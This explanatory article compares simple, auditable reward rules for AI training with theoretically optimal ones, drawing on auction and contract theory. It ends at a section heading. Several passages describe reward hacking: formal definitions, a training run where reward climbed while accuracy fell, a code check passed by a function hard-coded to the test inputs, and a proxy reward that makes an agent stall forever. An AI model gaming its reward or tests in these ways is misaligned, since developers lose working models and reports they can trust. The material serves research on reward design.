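# When simple, auditable rewards beat theoretically optimal ones in AI training

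## What makes a reward simple, auditable or optimal?

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores what an AI model does and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Companies that build language models use it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A pretrained model produces fluent text, both good and bad, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that somebody counts as good. Somebody therefore has to write a reward specification, the complete rule that turns an output or its consequences into the number that training raises.

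A developer can keep the reward rule short enough for people to check, or make it more elaborate to capture more of what the developer wants. The elaborate rule should give better results if its assumptions hold, but if they fail, it may give worse ones, and people may take a long time to notice. Economists have studied the same choice in auctions and contracts, where they could work out how much is lost by using a simple rule.

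### How a score changes a model

Each round of training starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem. The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has learned. The reward specification gives each answer a numerical score. In the most common version of the method, an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make answers that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable. A long training run repeats the same prompts many times. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

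In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because all its answers earn the same score. Many teams therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

The score covers only what it measures, and under enough pressure a model can drift into repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or tidy reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer. The usual brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training then maximises

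average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the policy writes. If the policy now gives probability 0.8 to an answer that had probability 0.2 at the start, that answer counts log 4, about 1.4, each time it appears. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and β = 0 lets it go wherever the score leads. Lambert notes that many teams training reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Their runs had grown longer, and their rewards, which came mostly from programs, held up better under pressure than learned scores do.

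### Where the number comes from

The plainest source is a program. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code pull the final number out of the answer and compare it with 77, and a match earns 1. For a request to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function and checks that inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. A program that accepts or rejects an output in this way is a verifier. (A function that returned those three values and rubbish for every other input would also earn full marks.)

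Many requests have no single correct answer. Two explanations of opportunity cost, for example, can both be correct while one is much better. For such requests, developers often use a learned reward model, a neural network that they train on human or AI judgements. People pick the better of two answers, and the network learns to score answers so that the difference between the scores predicts which one people pick. Under the usual formula, if the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, about 73 per cent of people would be expected to choose the first.

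The third source is a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Two of its ten criteria are that the answer contains exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total is the reward.

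These sources overlap. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats the program check as a special case of the rubric in which code can verify every criterion. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes between a learned judge and a program. That distinction is more useful here because a rubric can be scored by either one.

### Principals, agents and the gap between them

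Economists call the party who sets an incentive the principal and the party who responds to it the agent. In AI training, the principal is usually the developer and the agent is the model. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on what rewards can express, separates the same two roles. The designer holds the preferences, the learner receives the reward signal, and the designer may observe things the learner cannot.

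Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it. It assumes that participants pursue their own ends and know things the designer does not. For example, an auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and an employer paying commission cannot watch every sales call. Unlike an employee, a model in training is not paid and cannot refuse the work, but its developer, like the employer, has to rely on a signal that only partly matches the goal.

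In a few domains, a simple reward matches the developer's preferences exactly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures all that a player cares about, if draws are set aside. Elsewhere, the developer's preferences are too complicated to write out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes r\*, the reward that would express the designer's preferences, from r̂, the proxy that the agent actually optimises.

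Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but what the designer wanted declines or fails to improve. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Researchers have defined the term differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

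Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense, because no gain on the proxy can come with a loss of true value. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving things out of a reward can therefore be harmless or harmful, and it is hard to tell which in advance. They also proved that when all policies are considered, including those that act at random, a proxy passes their test only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant, so almost no usable reward would pass.

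*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical test for reward hacking, which starts from a base policy such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, as average speed correlates with short commutes. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking if the true reward ends up lower than under the base policy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines hacking more broadly, as any gain in the measure that comes from exploiting its gaps instead of improving the intended outcome. The broader definition suits a comparison of reward rules, because a training run that raises only the score is wasted even if the model is no worse.

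### Simple, auditable and fixed

A simple rule has few parameters and a short description, and a person can compute it by hand or with a short program. An auditable rule lets an outsider recompute a score, see why the output received it and test the rule for errors. A fixed rule stays the same throughout training. People confuse these properties because the textbook example, checking whether an answer equals 77, has all of them.

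Freezing the weights of a learned reward model makes it fixed, but does not make it simple, auditable or optimal. An outsider with the weights can reproduce a score, but the score comes from a very large network without an explanation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this opacity as a main reason for moving to written criteria.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives a worked example of the reverse case, a reward that is simple but not fixed. The reward has only two values, plus or minus a set amount. At the first step, the worst action earns the negative value and all the others earn the positive one. Once the learner has dropped that action, the designer rewrites the rule so that the second-worst action earns the negative value too, and so on down the list. One sentence can describe each version of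 the rule, but an outsider who sees only the last version cannot work out what an action earned at the first step. The reward is therefore auditable only if the designer saves every version.

A rule can be auditable without being simple or optimal. Suppose a rule for drafting a lease has four hundred requirements, each checked by a program, and a legal team revises them every week and logs each version and verdict. The rule would be too long for anyone to keep in mind, but anyone could look up why a particular draft lost three points.

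A short rubric in plain English is easy to mistake for a simple reward, because the complete rule also includes the judge that applies the rubric, usually a large language model.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

"Optimal" is harder to define, because different literatures use it for different things. In mechanism design, the optimal rule is the one that gives the designer the best expected result if the designer's stated model of the situation is true. The model covers what the agent can do, how likely each circumstance is and what each result is worth. From here on, "optimal rule" has this meaning. A rule can therefore be optimal for a model that is badly wrong. A difference between the designer's model and the truth is called misspecification.

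A second meaning is closeness to the designer's true preferences. Researchers use this meaning when they grade a reward model by how often it ranks two answers as a person would. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argued in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that even a hand-written reward is only a clue to those preferences, because designers choose it with particular training situations in mind and it may fail in new ones.

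Under the third meaning, the best reward is the one that produces the best behaviour. *Tiered Reward* (2022) frames this as the reward-design problem, in which the designer starts with the desired behaviour and looks for a reward that will produce it efficiently.

A reward that matches the developer's preferences more closely does not always produce better behaviour, even when there are only two possible outputs. Suppose that answer A is worth 0.7 to the developer and answer B is worth 0.5, that the starting model writes A 20 per cent of the time, and that β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.2. Lambert derives the exact solution for training with this penalty, in which the tuned policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). We can use this solution to compare two rewards.

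| Reward for A and B | How often the tuned model writes A | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 0.54 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 (the true values) | 40% | 0.58 |
| 1 and 0 (pass or fail) | 97% | 0.69 |

The pass-or-fail reward assigns both answers the wrong value, but it produces much better behaviour because it puts a larger gap between them, which outweighs the pull of the starting model. With only two outputs, this advantage is just a matter of scale, since the true values would do just as well if β were cut to a fifth.

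Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, put the rewards on a common scale and still found the effect. They trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. One of their training rewards ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them scores that lay close together. It raised the true reward more slowly than learned models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but spread their scores more widely. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect model even worked better than training on the true reward itself. They also proved a lower bound on the time a given improvement takes. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. Accuracy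 still mattered in longer runs, where gains from the imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and the true reward could start to fall.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) saw a similar mismatch with rubrics for medical questions. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the model trained with GPT oss 20B as judge scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. The reference judges were also language models, so agreement with them is only a proxy for accuracy. Very weak judges did harm training, and low agreement was a good way to identify them.

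A nearly correct reward can also lead to the worst available behaviour. Van Roy describes a task with a large prize M at the end of a slow journey and, just before it, a halfway point with a reward of -1 for each step spent there. A designer who knows that the halfway point leads somewhere good might assign it a twentieth of the prize. If the prize is large and the journey slow enough, the best policy under that reward is to reach the halfway point and stay there forever, losing 1 in true reward at every step. The flaw is a single number in a table of three, so a person who knew the task could find it by reading the table, which would not be possible if the reward were a network with billions of parameters.

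A developer choosing between a simple rule and an optimal one needs to know how much worse the simple rule will do if the model behind the optimal one is right, and how much better it will do if that model is wrong. The developer also needs to know who, inside or outside the company, could find errors in either rule.

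## How much does simplicity cost when the designer's model is right?

Economists compare simple rules with the optimal rule by dividing what the optimal rule earns by what the best simple rule earns. The largest value of this quotient across all the situations considered is called the approximation ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the simple rule always earns at least half of the optimum. These comparisons favor the optimal rule because they assume the designer knows every probability exactly. Roughgarden (2014), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, concludes that simple rules may be good enough if one of them comes close to the optimum, but that the problem needs a complex rule if all of them fall far short.

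### Selling one item

Suppose a seller has one item and one possible buyer, whose value for the item is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The buyer accepts a price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected revenue is p(1 − p). The best price, which economists call the monopoly price, is 1/2, and it earns 1/4 on average. In 1981 Roger Myerson proved that no other way of selling to a single buyer, however elaborate, earns more than the best posted price.

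With several bidders, the seller can run a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding their true values, because a bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If bidders' values come independently from the same well-behaved distribution, Myerson's optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve (a minimum price) equal to the monopoly price, so the seller needs to know only that price.

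The optimal auction becomes much harder to follow when the bidders differ. Myerson's rule turns each bid b into a virtual bid,

b − (1 − F(b)) / f(b)

where F(b) is the probability that this bidder's value is at most b, and f is the corresponding density. The highest positive virtual bid wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose Ann's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual bids are then 2b − 1 and 2b − 2. If Ann bids 0.8 and Bob bids 1.2, the virtual bids are 0.6 and 0.4, so Ann gets the item for 0.7 although Bob offered more. Bob could check this result only with both distributions in hand.

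Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer found in 1996 that a seller who can attract one more bidder often doesn't need to know the distribution of bidders' values. Under the same conditions that make Myerson's auction simple, a second-price auction with no reserve and one extra bidder earns at least as much as the optimal auction with the original bidders. In the uniform case, a plain second-price auction with two bidders earns the lower of their two values, which averages 1/3, while the best posted price to one bidder earns 1/4. With three bidders, the plain auction earns 1/2, while the optimal auction with two earns 5/12.

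Roughgarden also shows that a seller who knows only what one earlier buyer was willing to pay can charge the next buyer that amount and earn at least half of what the monopoly price would. This is because each bidder in a two-bidder auction in effect faces the other's bid as a price, so each contributes half of the revenue, and the total is at least the one-bidder optimum. In the uniform case, this rule earns 1/6, or two-thirds of the optimum.

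*Simple versus Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2009) examines how much of this still holds when bidders differ and the seller may be able to serve several at once. It proves the following guarantees.

| Simple rule | Share of optimal revenue, at least | Condition on bidders' values |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price rule, with each bidder's own monopoly price as reserve | 50% | Monotone hazard rate |
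| Second-price rule with no reserve, after duplicating every bidder | 33% | Monotone hazard rate |
| One item, with the same reserve for everyone | 25% | Regular |

A distribution has a monotone hazard rate if f/(1 − F) never falls as the value rises. As a price goes up, the fraction of remaining buyers who drop out with each small increase then never shrinks. A distribution is regular if a higher bid never produces a lower virtual bid, which is a weaker condition. Both conditions limit how much of the revenue can come from rare, very high values.

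Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose there are ten bidders. The first has a value of 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0, the second has a value of 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0, and so on up to the tenth, whose value is ten billion with probability one in ten billion. A seller who quotes each bidder a separate price, starting with the one whose possible value is highest, earns almost 10 on average, because each bidder contributes about 1. Any single price earns at most about 1.1, since it is too high for some bidders and far too low for the others. Adding more such bidders widens the gap without limit.

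Later work has improved the figures. Feng and Jin (2024) report in *Beyond Regularity* that for one item and regular values, even a single take-it-or-leave-it price for all bidders, with no auction, earns at least 38 per cent of the optimal revenue. They also point out that some ordinary distributions, such as an exponential distribution with a minimum value imposed, fail the standard conditions. Under a looser condition that includes these cases, the single price still earns at least 27 per cent.

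### Selling several items

The optimal rule can become unmanageable with just one buyer and two items. Suppose the buyer values the first item at 1 or 2 and the second at 1 or 3, with every combination equally likely, and values the pair at the sum. Selling the items separately earns 2.5 on average, selling only the pair earns 2.25, and no list of fixed prices for the items and the pair earns more than 2.5.

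The seller can earn more with a lottery. Suppose the seller offers both items for 4, or the first item plus a half chance of the second for 2.5. A buyer with values 2 and 1 takes the lottery, and every buyer who values the second item at 3 takes the pair (assuming that indifferent buyers choose the more expensive offer). Average revenue rises to 2.625. The seller would like to sell both items to the buyer with values 2 and 1 for 3, but then the buyers who would have paid 4 would also pay 3. The lottery avoids this because buyers who value the second item at 3 would lose as much by accepting a half chance of it as they would save on the price.

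With more possible values, more such lotteries become useful. The optimal sale can need a continuum of them, and finding it is computationally intractable even when each item has only two possible values (Huang, 2026, *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions*). The law may also restrict random sales, and a seller may find it hard to run them in a way that buyers trust (Rubinstein, *The Complexity of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*).

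Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues proved in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014) that if the buyer's values for the items are independent, the better of selling every item separately and selling everything as one bundle always earns at least a sixth of the optimal revenue. The seller needs both options, because bundling alone can fall short of the optimum by a factor close to the number of items, and separate selling alone by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that number. Bundling works well when many ordinary values add up to a predictable total, and separate prices work well when most of the revenue comes from an occasional high value for a single item.

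The true cost is lower than the original bound suggested. Other researchers soon lowered the bound on the ratio from 6 to 5.2, where it stayed for about a decade. Several new proofs then brought it down quickly in the autumn of 2026, including a bound of 3.52 from an AI agent system at Google, 2.645 from Huang, and 2.5 from Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026) in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*. Giannakopoulos and Hahn also constructed a case in which the ratio is 2.19, so in the worst case the seller keeps between 40 and 46 per cent of the optimum. Most cases are milder, and in the two-item example above, selling separately earns 95 per cent. For two items with identical, independent distributions, Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved that it always earns at least 78 per cent.

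Huang also extended Bulow and Klemperer's theorem to any number of items. If the items' values are independent and regular, a second-price auction for the whole bundle with two bidders earns at least as much as the optimal sale to one bidder.

All of these guarantees require the values for different items to be independent. *Fine-Grained Buy-Many Mechanisms Are Not Much Better Than Bundling* (2022) cites earlier proofs that when values are correlated, every simple method can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, even with only two items.

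### Paying for results instead of actions

A principal who cannot watch the agent work has to pay for results, and economists study this problem with the hidden-action model. The agent chooses one of n actions, each with a cost to the agent and a known probability of leading to each outcome. The principal sees only the outcome and receives its value. A contract sets a payment for each outcome. No payment may be negative, because otherwise the principal could sell the project to the agent for a fixed fee. The agent picks the action with the highest expected payment minus cost, and breaks ties in the principal's favour.

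*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with three actions and three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected reward | Cost to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| High effort | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 2 |

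The optimal contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others. High effort brings the agent an expected payment of 2.5 at a cost of 2, and moderate effort brings 1.5 at a cost of 1. Both leave the agent 0.5. The agent breaks the tie in favor of high effort, so the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. With any payment below 3, the agent would prefer moderate effort to high effort.

The principal pays nothing for the outcome worth 1 because that outcome is three times as likely under moderate effort as under high effort, so a payment for it would mainly reward the action the principal does not want. If the principal added a payment of 1 for it, the agent would net 1 from moderate effort and only 2/3 from high effort. The agent would switch to moderate effort, and the principal's result would fall from 3.5 to 2.

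A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of whatever the principal receives. The agent nets 4α − 1 from moderate effort and 6α − 2 from high effort. The agent therefore makes no effort until the share reaches 1/4, where the principal keeps three-quarters of 4, or 3. The agent switches to high effort at a share of 1/2, where the principal keeps half of 6, which is also 3. Every other share earns the principal less, so the best linear contract earns one-seventh less than the optimal contract.

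The optimal contract earns an extra 0.5 because it uses the detailed probabilities. Suppose instead that moderate effort led to the outcome worth 7 with probability 4/7, high effort led to it with probability 6/7, and both otherwise led to 0. The expected rewards would still be 4 and 6, so linear contracts would earn the same as before. The optimal contract would also earn only 3, because there would no longer be a middling outcome that indicates moderate effort.

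### When a linear contract is expensive

The gap can be much wider than a seventh. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) shows that with n actions, the worst-case ratio between the optimal contract and the best linear one is exactly n. If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to log H, and if the highest cost is C times the lowest, in proportion to log C. Each limit holds regardless of the other quantities. A linear contract therefore does very badly only when there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously. Having few outcomes doesn't limit the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with only three.

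The proof that the ratio cannot exceed n follows the agent's choices as the share rises from 0 to 1. The agent moves in steps to actions that cost more and produce more. At the share where each move happens, the agent is indifferent between the old action and the new one, so the principal receives the whole increase in surplus (expected reward minus cost). That increase is at most the principal's total payoff at that share, which is at most what the best linear contract earns. The agent passes through at most n actions, so the largest possible surplus is at most n times what the best linear contract earns. No contract can give the principal more than the whole surplus, so the same bound holds for the optimal contract.

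To show that the ratio can reach n, they built a case in which every step is equally unrewarding. Here is a version with four actions, each of which always leads to a different outcome.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Surplus | Smallest share that induces it | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

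Rewards grow tenfold at each step and costs rise by nearly as much, so the agent needs an ever larger share of the reward to choose the next action up. Whatever share the principal offers, the principal's payoff is at most 1. The optimal contract pays 996.3 for the outcome worth 1,000 and nothing for any other, which just covers the agent's cost and leaves the principal 3.7, or 3.7 times the most that sharing can leave. Steeper steps can bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 4. With ten actions and tenfold steps the ratio is 9.1, but the best outcome must be worth a billion times as much as the worst.

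The optimal contract in this case is a single bonus for a single result, which anyone could understand and check. The example therefore shows that a fixed share can fall far short of the optimum, not that every simple rule does. Another construction in the same paper is more troubling for simplicity, because the ratio is n − 1 even against the best monotone contract. A monotone contract never pays less for a better outcome.

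### Uncertainty about the agent

The four-action case also requires the principal to know the agent's costs very precisely. With a bonus of 996.3 the agent takes the best action, but with a bonus of 996.2 it takes the zero-cost action. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal who knows how likely each cost per unit of effort is, but not the cost of the particular agent. The principal's model is still right, since the probabilities are correct.

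With enough uncertainty about the agent's costs, the worst-case ratio between what the optimal contract and a linear contract earn no longer grows with the number of actions. Fine-tuned payments lose much of their advantage because a payment high enough for an agent with high costs overpays one with low costs. If costs can be as low as zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, a linear contract earns at least half of what the optimal contract does. If costs are uniformly distributed from zero up to a level at which no effort is worth paying for, a linear contract is exactly optimal.

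A wide range of possible costs does not always keep the gap between simple and optimal rewards small. Alon and colleagues describe a task where the agent's cost is uniform between 1 and 100, but only agents with costs barely above 1 can do anything worthwhile. The principal is then in effect dealing with an agent of known cost, and the gap can again grow in proportion to the number of actions. They advise against reading too much into the exact constants, because it matters more whether the gap stays fixed or grows as actions are added.

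### Why optimal contracts are hard to read

A computer can easily find an optimal contract by solving one linear program for each action and picking the best result, but understanding the answer is harder. The 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues has an example with four actions and six outcomes, in which the optimal payments are roughly as follows.

| Value of outcome to principal | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
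|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to agent | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

An agent who delivers 5 receives 3.93, and an agent who delivers 5.2 receives nothing. A salesperson on this contract would have a reason to hide or cancel orders. The contract pays nothing for 5.2 because that outcome can come only from the most costly action, which adds so little to the expected reward that the principal prefers the next most costly one. Nobody could work this out from the list of payments alone.

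In this example, the principal earns 2.95 with the odd contract and 2.01 with the best linear one. The best linear contract gives the agent a share of zero, because any share large enough to change the agent's behaviour costs the principal more than it brings in. The principal therefore accepts the least effort.

Alon and colleagues also found that when only the agent knows its cost, the principal's best result can get worse as agents' costs fall. In the same setting, they found that the optimal contract can become a menu of payment lists that grows without limit, even with only two outcomes.

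Optimal contracts also react sharply to small changes in their inputs. In the three-action example, raising the cost of high effort from 2 to 2.2 raises the payment needed for the best outcome from 3 to 3.6. If the cost rises further, high effort is no longer worth paying for, and a payment of 2, enough for moderate effort, becomes optimal. From that point on, a linear contract with a share of 1/4 earns as much as the optimal one.

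The best linear share can jump too, and in this example it drops from 1/2 to 1/4 once the cost of high effort exceeds 2. But it depends only on each action's cost and expected reward, whereas the optimal contract can depend on every probability in the table. For a principal who knows the expected rewards but not the full probabilities, a linear contract offers the best worst-case guarantee.

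## What happens when the designer's model is wrong?

An optimal rule uses everything the designer believes, so a single false belief can ruin it. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives an example with one item and two bidders, whose values for it are random numbers between 0 and 1. Half the time the two values are identical, and half the time they are independent. The higher bidder wins and pays the full bid, which would normally tempt both bidders to bid less than their values. But each must also accept a side bet, receiving 1 from the seller if the two bids match and paying 1 if they differ. Honest bidders break even on the bet. A bidder who bids below value is certain to lose the bet, and this loss is larger than any saving on the price. The seller therefore collects the winner's entire value, 0.583 on average.

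Now suppose the values match only 40 per cent of the time, and the bidders know this. The bet costs each of them 0.2 on average. Winning the item brings no profit to offset this loss, so they stay away and the seller earns nothing. A plain second-price auction would have earned 0.417 under the seller's original belief, and it still earns 0.4.

In *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (a 1987 chapter reissued online in 2013), the economist Robert Wilson asked theorists to rely less on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. One of his examples was one participant's beliefs about another's preferences. Economists now use "Wilson doctrine" for the broader demand that a mechanism work without exact probabilities or exact formulas for what people want. According to Carroll, Wilson agrees with the doctrine in spirit but was surprised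 to be credited with it.

### Actions the principal does not know about

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) has the best-known result of this kind for contracts. It uses the hidden-action model of the previous section, except that the principal knows some of the agent's actions and the agent may also have others, with any cost from zero upwards and any probabilities over outcomes. The principal has no idea how likely the agent is to have any particular unknown action, so it judges each contract by its worst-case guarantee, which is the least the principal could earn on average whatever else the agent can do. Carroll proved that no single contract, however elaborate, has a better guarantee than the best linear one.

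The guarantee of a linear contract takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the agent receives a share a of the output, and the best action the principal knows of would give the agent an expected payoff of U after costs. The agent will take an unknown action only if it pays at least as well, so the agent's payoff is at least U. Costs are never negative, so the expected payment to the agent is also at least U. For every unit that the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − a)/a. The principal can therefore count on at least

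((1 − a)/a) × U

without knowing anything about the action the agent takes. In Carroll's own illustration, the agent gets a third of the output and has a known action worth 400 under that contract, so the principal is sure of at least 800.

### A shortcut in the three-action example

In the three-action example, the optimal contract paid the agent 3, only for the outcome worth 7, which left the agent 0.5 and the principal 3.5. Suppose the principal's model omitted an action that costs the agent nothing and produces the outcome worth 7 with probability 0.2 and the outcome worth 0 otherwise.

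Under the optimal contract, this shortcut pays the agent 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which beats the 0.5 from high effort. The agent therefore takes it, and the principal's result falls from 3.5 to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Under a half share, the shortcut pays the agent 0.7 and honest effort still pays 1, so the agent ignores the shortcut. The principal still earns 3, assuming as before that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor.

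The table compares this case with the worst that any unknown action could do.

| Contract | Principal's result, model right | With the shortcut | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for the top outcome, otherwise nothing | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Quarter share | 3 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Half share | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 57.7 per cent share | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.07 |
| 4.1 for the top outcome, otherwise nothing | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

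Under the optimal contract, the worst shortcut reaches the top outcome with probability slightly above 1/6, which is just enough to pay the agent more than 0.5 and leaves the principal with about 4/6, or 0.67. Under the half share, the formula guarantees the principal 1 × 1 = 1. Carroll also showed that, for a known action with expected reward R and cost c, the best share is √(c/R), which guarantees the principal (√R − √c)². For high effort, R = 6 and c = 2, so the best share is 0.577 and the guarantee is 1.07. For moderate effort, the guarantee is 1.

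A quarter share earns the principal as much as a half share if the model is right, but it guarantees the principal nothing if the model is wrong. Moderate effort gives the agent a net gain of exactly zero, so the agent prefers any free action that has some chance of producing output. If that action reached the top outcome one time in a hundred, the principal's expected payoff would fall from 3 to about 0.05. A linear contract therefore doesn't protect the principal against errors in the model if its share is tuned as finely as an optimal contract's payments.

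The example also illustrates why a nonlinear contract is never the only one with the best guarantee. Under the optimal contract, the shortcuts that hurt the principal most are mixtures of the outcomes worth 0 and 7, which pay the agent 0 and 3. A straight line through those two payments is a linear contract that gives the agent a 3/7 share. The principal still keeps 4 for every 3 paid to the agent on these mixtures, because the new contract changes only the payment for the outcome worth 1, from nothing to 3/7. That raises the agent's best known payoff from 0.5 to 0.71, and with it the principal's guarantee from 0.67 to 0.95.

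Carroll's proof does the same for a contract of any shape. It takes the mixture of outcomes that is worst for the principal among those the agent might accept. It then draws a straight line that meets the contract's average payment at that point and is nowhere below the contract. Paying along this line leaves the agent at least as well off and the principal's guarantee no lower. If the line includes a fixed payment, the principal can drop it because it does not affect the agent's choice.

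Linearity seems to explain only part of the share's robustness. In the last row of the table, a single bonus of 4.1 guarantees almost as much as the best share does. The original bonus of 3 is fragile mainly because it leaves the agent so little, and an optimal contract never pays the agent more than the model requires.

### How far the theorem reaches

Carroll showed that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that the agent might produce valuable output at no cost, which can seem unrealistic. The result also holds if the principal fears only one unknown action, provided that action could be anything. It would no longer hold if the principal knew that any unknown action must closely resemble a known one.

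The shape of the best contract can also change. If the minimum cost of an action depends on how variable its output is, the contract with the best guarantee may include the square of output. If the principal can observe other variables related to cost, the best contract may weight each of them.

The theorem also assumes that the agent gets nothing from an action except the payment. The model can accommodate small private benefits, but Carroll warns that it does not suit cases where they might be very large, such as when an agent could steal the entire output. No contract would then guarantee the principal anything.

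Carroll compared only non-random contracts. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, found that whenever the best linear contract gives the agent a positive share, a principal who picks at random between linear contracts has a strictly better guarantee than one who commits to a single contract. Roughly speaking, an unknown action that does the most damage under one share does less under another, so no single action can do the most damage under both. An auditor would have to check the random draw as well as the payment.

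### Knowing only the average rewards

A principal may know all of the agent's actions and still be unsure what they lead to. The result at the end of the previous section, for a principal who knows only costs and average rewards, comes from Dütting and colleagues (2018). *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a short argument for why linear contracts have the best guarantee in this case too.

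Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 7, and the principal knows only each action's average outcome. Any average in that range can come from a mixture of 0 and 7, so the principal cannot rule out that every action produces only those two outcomes. The straight line between any contract's payments for 0 and 7 is itself a contract, and it pays the same as the original when only those outcomes occur. The line's expected payments depend only on averages, so the principal earns the same amount with it in every other case too. The original contract's worst case is therefore no better for the principal than what the line guarantees.

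In the three-action example, the average rewards are 0, 4 and 6. If moderate effort in fact produces 7 with probability 4/7 and 0 otherwise, the bonus of 3 makes moderate effort worth 0.71 to the agent, more than high effort could be worth. The agent then chooses moderate effort, and the principal earns 2.29 instead of 3.5. The half share earns the principal 3 under any probabilities that give the same averages. The quarter share does too, although it guaranteed nothing against unknown actions.

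Zuo extends the result to an agent who divides effort among several tasks, each with its own measured signal. The principal knows the average signals each division of effort would produce, but not how the signals vary around those averages. A linear contract with a separate rate for each task then gives the best guarantee.

The argument for two extreme outcomes does not work here, because many different mixtures of signals can have the same averages. Zuo instead calculates the agent's highest expected pay for each division of effort, over all the mixtures consistent with it. One division of effort always maximises this amount minus its cost. A plane that touches the graph of the highest expected pay at that point is a linear contract plus a fixed payment, which the principal can again drop. Under this contract, the agent chooses the same division of effort, and the principal earns at least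 as much as the original contract guarantees.

*Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for an agent who can combine any number of separate actions, as long as the principal knows the average reward of each combination.

### Setting a price with the wrong probabilities

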